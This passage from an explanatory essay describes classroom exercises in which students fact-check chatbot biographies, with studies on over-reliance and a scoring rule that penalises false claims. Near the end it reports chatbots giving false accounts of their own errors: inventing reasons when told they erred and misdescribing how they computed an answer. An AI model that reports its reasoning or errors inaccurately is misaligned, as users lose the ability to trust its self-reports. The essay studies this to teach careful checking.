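A teacher who repeated Howell's assignment today would probably get a much less dramatic result. Suppose 63 students each asked GPT-5 for a biography with 30 claims. At the error rates OpenAI measured in August 2025, probably no more than about 43 of the biographies would contain a false claim without web search, and no more than about 16 with it. With search, most students would have no false claims to find, and might conclude that chatbots no longer need checking.

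Invented references have become rarer too, at least for well-known subjects. The University of Amsterdam tested an assignment that asked for general sources on a political topic, and every reference ChatGPT suggested was real and important. The university also tells teachers that chatbots still do worse with little-known works. They also tend to cite an article for its main argument, when an essay needs a source for a specific claim. This error takes longer to find than an invented book, which a student can rule out in seconds, because the student has to read the source to learn that it doesn't support the claim. In a June 2025 lesson described in *I would have completely trusted the LLM’s response*, Li, Liu and colleagues therefore taught web search as only a partial remedy.

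Bad citations had certainly not disappeared from classrooms by 2025. Baron and Pineo (2026), in *Same Class, New Approach*, teach an online course on records scandals at the University of Maryland. In 2024, 67 of their 100 students used AI on the first essay, although the course forbade it. The next year, they had students paste the essay question into a free chatbot and criticise the answer in four steps:

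- find clear errors, including invented or wrongly attributed sources;
- identify what is superficial, out of date or left out;
- add material from their own reading;
- reflect on how to use such answers in future.

Breaches of the course's AI rules fell from 99 to 52, a drop of 47%. Baron and Pineo give the drop as 52.5%, which is actually the share that remained. Baron and Pineo also put more emphasis on accurate citations that year, so the new exercise may not explain the whole drop. In both years, invented or inaccurate references were among the signs of forbidden AI use, and they concluded that students mainly need better training in checking sources.

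Students elsewhere describe similar problems. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) reports a survey of 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025. Nearly a quarter of their 87 comments on types of hallucination concerned wrong or non-existent sources. One student had asked for a scientist's biography and got a detailed answer with dates, education and achievements, some of them false. The survey didn't ask when these errors happened, so some may come from much older models. A few students said newer models hallucinate less.

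The name-only exercise has probably changed most. A current chatbot may decline to describe a student it can't identify, as some of the models in Li and Shi's study often did. Howell's students never saw a chatbot do this. If the chatbot can search, it may find the student's own web page and summarise it correctly. It may also find someone else with the same name and produce a false biography with links to real pages. These predictions are based on tests of models, not classroom reports, because Carnegie Mellon's guide gives no results.

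### Names and personal details

Asking a chatbot "Who is this?" about a classmate can embarrass or harm that student, a risk that an essay on Douglass doesn't carry. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT the same question about himself, it falsely called him a murderer. In Carnegie Mellon's exercise, another student sees the answer first and reads it to the group. If the chatbot searches the web, a true answer can be just as unwelcome, such as an old news story or a home town the student would rather not discuss.

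Instead of using their real names, the university's students can invent a name or choose an obscure place or topic they know well. An invented name protects the student as long as it doesn't belong to somebody else, but it changes the exercise, because every detail the chatbot supplies is then false and the only good response is to decline to answer. A topic such as a small home town keeps the main advantage of a real name, because the student can spot a made-up detail without research. The guide also tells teachers to consider FERPA, the American law on the privacy of student records, and whether the university has vetted the software.

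Exercises that start from a personal sketch give the company more information. BCcampus' *Assignment 1 About Me*, from a course for teachers, suggests starting from an existing text such as a biography or cover letter. Participants then post the finished profile to a forum with a link to the whole ChatGPT conversation. Classmates can therefore read everything they typed, including details they cut from the final version. The only privacy advice in the instructions is to understand the terms and conditions before signing up.

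Teachers can avoid most of this. Bridges and Park offered to run the prompt for any student who didn't want to open an account, and emailed the result. The writing teacher Anna Mills had her students check claims and references that ChatGPT had already generated, so the students didn't need to enter anything about themselves. For a biography, the teacher can volunteer as the subject, as Lynx did, and let the class guess which details are false before giving the answers.

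## Whether learners notice the errors, and an exercise built on the evidence

Controlled studies suggest that people who use a chatbot to learn a new subject miss many of its errors. They have other things to think about, whereas students who mark a chatbot's essay know they are looking for mistakes.

### Errors in the middle of a lesson

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, could ask the chatbot questions, read an online textbook or search the web while they worked through practice problems. A button under each of the chatbot's answers let them report a problem, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

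Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that participants had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, while a group whose chatbot made none got 60–66% right. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways too, but the gap is very large.

Some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who know too little to notice a conflict. Participants with less prior knowledge lost more accuracy when they encountered errors. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Tiffany Li suggests that teachers introduce such chatbots only after students have learned the basics.

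Even people who know the field miss many of an AI's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with people recruited online on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online participants 75.5%. Some would have been wrong without the suggestion, but a group that saw no suggestions did better on the same questions. Shoufan and Esmaeil cite research in which medical trainees detected hallucinations with only 55% accuracy.

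Things other than the chatbot's errors can also go wrong. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. The most common outcome, by a narrow margin, was that the student followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong.

### Looking for planted errors

*Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen* (Fan and Chang, 2026) tested students who knew they had to find problems. Fan and Chang randomly assigned 744 undergraduates in China to four ways of writing reports, three of which used AI. After four rounds, 639 students took a final test without AI. In one part, they checked an AI-generated report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors, including fabricated citations, faulty logic and conclusions that contradicted the data. An error counted as found only if the student explained what was wrong.

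| What students did in the four rounds | Planted errors found | Score for a new report, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged and revised a whole AI draft | 61% | 16.0 |
| Accepted or rejected the AI's edits to their own draft | 51% | 15.9 |
| Revised their own draft using the AI's feedback | 53% | 14.6 |
| Worked without AI | 51% | 14.6 |

The average across all students was 54%, much higher than the 15% in the statistics lesson. But the tasks were very different, so comparing the figures can't show how much it helps to know that a text contains errors.

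Practice at judging whole drafts helped students find about one more error out of 12. Students who had judged only the AI's edits wrote better reports than the control group but were no better at finding errors, so a teacher can't infer one skill from the other. There was almost no correlation between students' satisfaction with their own work and the number of errors they had caught (r = 0.015).

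Some students also passed the judging back to the AI. In the group that had to evaluate whole drafts, students used an average of 28% of their prompts to ask the model to make the judgement. The final test came straight after the last round, so the study didn't measure how long the improvement lasted.

### Wording and trust

Li believes that chatbots' eloquence makes them seem competent, which leads people to trust them. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues changed how the chatbot wrote. When it always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Hedging every answer doesn't show learners which ones are wrong. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors of logic but didn't lead them to consult other resources more.

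People's confidence in a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In a small study reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants eventually agreed with it in nine. Their confidence in those nine answers averaged 6.15 out of 7, compared with 5.97 when they agreed with a correct answer.

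An explanation can make this worse. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on incorrect ones. It also cites evidence that confidence scores bring people's trust closer to a system's accuracy but don't improve their decisions, because people can't tell which answers with similar scores are correct. Some readers may also misunderstand the scores. One person interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) thought high confidence meant the system had already verified its answer.

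Using a chatbot can also make people less willing to admit that they don't know something. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that usually got the questions wrong. Without the model, people admitted ignorance 44% of the time and were right 27% of the time. With access to it, those figures fell to 3% and 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised them only to 8% and 16%.

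These studies varied hedging, length, explanations or access to a chatbot. They support the view that confident presentation raises trust, but they don't isolate the effect of fluent prose.

Asking students whether they "trust" a chatbot can also be misleading. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots. Some deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers intended. Asking whether a particular statement is true avoids this problem.

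### Warnings, training and feedback

Telling students that chatbots make mistakes may just make them reject more answers, whether right or wrong. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school students eight maths puzzles with suggestions from ChatGPT, half of them wrong. About half the students first read a short text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it.

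| Group | Accepted wrong suggestions | Rejected correct suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Read the text on limitations | 49% | 37% |
| Read only a general introduction | 56% | 19% |

Only the difference in the last column was statistically significant. Overall, students who had read about ChatGPT's limitations made the right choice about a suggestion 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The sample is very small, but research on AI advice about images found something similar. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that calls for scepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it.

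Standard warnings have had little effect on behaviour either. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk warnings lowered people's trust in chatbots for health information but did not change how confident they felt about deciding when to use them. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial in which warnings hardly changed medical students' diagnoses, perhaps because the students already gave ChatGPT's advice little weight.

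Practice looks more promising. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15. Some attended a two-hour workshop where they learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days later, all the pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. Some of the prompts they were given left out important information, which tended to produce poor answers. After using one of these prompts, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. The workshop pupils also judged answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 against 10.3 out of 20). The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also didn't cover checking facts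 against outside sources.

The best-studied way to teach such checking is lateral reading, in which readers leave a page to look up its source on other sites. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) combined 64 controlled studies of lessons on judging sources. The average improvement was 0.42 standard deviations, and lateral reading had the largest effects. But results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a small harm (−0.33) to a large benefit (1.17).

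The gains may also fade. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised study of 2,666 German adults. Some learned lateral reading and others learned to search for evidence on a particular claim. Both groups improved slightly, but two weeks later the researchers could no longer distinguish them from the control group, which had improved too. Searching for the claim is more useful when a chatbot answers from memory, because the answer has no source to investigate.

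People also need to find out when they were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned whether to trust their chatbot. The accurate one persuaded them 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without this feedback, the accurate chatbot persuaded people 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

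### What a wrong example can teach

Research on worked examples offers one reason correcting errors might help people learn. To explain why a solution is wrong, students have to identify the step that fails and the rule it breaks, which they can skip when they read a correct solution. Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl published experiments on this in 2007, using probability problems. A mixture of correct and incorrect solutions helped learners with good prior knowledge solve new kinds of problem. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with correct solutions alone, though having the errors marked helped them.

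Guidance seems to matter more than explanation. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested an AI tutor that asked beginners questions to help them correct their own mistakes, and they resolved 64% of them. The study found no reliable benefit from explaining the correct answer instead of just showing it, although learners rated the explanations as more effective.

This reasoning applies only partly to biographies. Correcting a wrong step in a probability problem can teach a student a rule to use again, while correcting a wrong birthday teaches only that one date. A false claim that Frederick Douglass persuaded Lincoln to issue the Emancipation Proclamation is more instructive, because students have to work out the order of events to refute it.

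Marking biographies may therefore make students better at spotting errors in a text they know to be faulty, as Fan and Chang's students did. They will probably also learn a little about the person. It is much less certain that they will rely on chatbots more wisely afterwards. A test of that has to include true statements, because otherwise a student could catch every error by rejecting everything.

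There seems to be no controlled study of the biography exercise itself. The task closest in form is in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), where people get 12 statements from a chatbot, each with a link to a source, and mark them correct, incorrect or unsure. The exercise below combines methods that each have some support, but nobody knows yet how well they work together.

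### Four people, eight biographies

Each group of students asks a chatbot about four people, first with web search off and then with it on.

| Person | Who can check the text | Weakness it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A famous person, such as Frederick Douglass | Anyone with good reference works | A false date or cause in a mostly accurate text |
| A person known locally, such as a mayor from the 1950s | Anyone with access to local newspapers and archives | Invented detail about someone the model has stored little about |
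| A participant who has agreed to take part | That person | False details that nobody else would notice |
| An invented person | The teacher who made up the name | Failure to abstain |

The teacher can be the participant, as Lynx was, and should read the text before the class does in case it contains an accusation. A local figure from the past is better than a living neighbour, who has not agreed to take part. The teacher should also check beforehand that no real person has the invented name.

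1. Students write down what they already know about the famous and local figures. This gives them something to compare with the answer. Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, randomly assigned 42 students to different rules for using AI over a course. Those who had to think first ended up rating the AI as less credible than those who could use it freely. The study didn't test whether they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.
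2. They request each biography in a new conversation, with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned off. Everyone uses the same wording, because a request for more detail can itself lead to more errors.
3. They split each text into atomic facts, as FActScore does. Each student privately marks the facts they doubt and gives a reason. This shows which errors fluent prose concealed from them.
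4. They look up every fact, including those that nobody doubted, and mark it supported, false or unverifiable. For biographies written with web search, they also open the links and check that each page is about the right person. This can reveal a text that combines two people with the same name.
5. The teacher goes through the correct labels, and students compare them with their original doubts. Without this step, they may leave with the same trust they arrived with.

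Students should do the checking in step 4 themselves. MIT Media Lab asks whether handing fact-checking to AI strengthens or weakens people's own ability to do it. Digital Inquiry Group's *AI Chatbot Claims* is a ready-made lesson on this step, in which students investigate a chatbot's claims through lateral reading.

Comparing the two rounds also shows where search helps. It will probably correct some errors about the famous person, but it can do little for the participant if nothing about them is online. It should find nothing about the invented person, so any biography the chatbot writes after searching is especially hard to excuse.

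### Scoring 20 facts

Suppose the biography of the former mayor contains 20 atomic facts, and the students mark 12 supported, 6 false and 2 unverifiable. Its factual precision is 12/20, or 60%. The class also gives it a score that penalises false statements:

score = supported − 3 × false

This gives 12 − 18 = −6. Unverifiable facts neither gain nor lose points. The table compares this biography with two other possible replies.

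| Reply | Supported | False | Unverifiable | Precision | Score without a penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long biography | 12 | 6 | 2 | 60% | 12 | −6 |
| Short biography | 4 | 0 | 1 | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty for false facts, the long biography wins easily. Most tests of language models have no such penalty, so they reward guessing in the same way. With the penalty, the biography scores lower than a blank page. A penalty of 3 suits a reader who wants a statement only if it is more than 75% likely to be true. Of the 18 facts the students could confirm or refute, 12 (67%) were true. With those 12 true facts, the biography would have broken even if only four others had been false.

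The two unverifiable facts don't affect this conclusion. The score would be −4 if both turned out to be true and −12 if both turned out to be false. Students should still report them separately from the false facts, since precision alone doesn't distinguish the two.

A biography of the invented person with eight facts scores −24, against zero for declining.

Students can also score their own doubts from step 3. Suppose a student doubted five facts about the mayor, three of them false and two supported. That student found half of the six errors and wrongly doubted 2 of the 12 supported facts. A student who doubted all 20 facts would have found every error but would not have learned which statements to believe.

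### Asking the model why

Finally, students point out one false statement and ask the model why it made the error. They then decide what evidence could confirm its explanation. The replies below are invented.

| The model's explanation | What students can check |
|---|---|
| The web page I found gives 1959 as the year of birth. | Whether the page exists and gives that year |
| I confused the mayor with an architect of the same name. | Whether there was such an architect, but not whether this caused the error |
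| I was trying to be helpful and filled in a gap. | Nothing |

Students can learn the most from the second reply. They may find the architect and think they have confirmed the explanation, when they have shown only that it is possible. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 was just as plausible but false.

Students can also ask the model why it got a fact wrong when it actually got it right. If it apologises and invents a reason, they have seen it accept a false premise. Shoufan and Esmaeil observe that when a chatbot apologises and changes its answer, it creates an illusion that it has learned something. To test whether it has, students can repeat the original request in a new conversation with search and memory off. The old error may well return, because the correction was only in the earlier conversation.

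### If the model makes no errors

A class may find no errors, especially with web search. Students can first record that result, which is evidence about the chatbot they use. A biography with 20 supported facts earns 20 points, and students who doubted some of those facts can see they were too suspicious. The class can then look for important omissions and for links that don't support the sentences they follow. Students can also ask the chatbot for details that a model writing freely might leave out, such as exact dates or a childhood anecdote.

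Another option is to use a weaker model. Islam and colleagues used a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, which runs on many laptops and makes errors often enough for students to notice. But students may draw the wrong conclusions about much stronger systems. One student in the study saw the small model hallucinate and assumed that bigger models must hallucinate even more.

The teacher can also plant errors in an accurate biography and keep a list of them, as Fan and Chang did. The teacher can then measure exactly what each student finds, but the results don't show how often chatbots make such errors, so the teacher should tell the class afterwards who wrote them. Some groups should receive the accurate version unchanged. If they report as many errors as the others, they have learned to be suspicious without learning to check.
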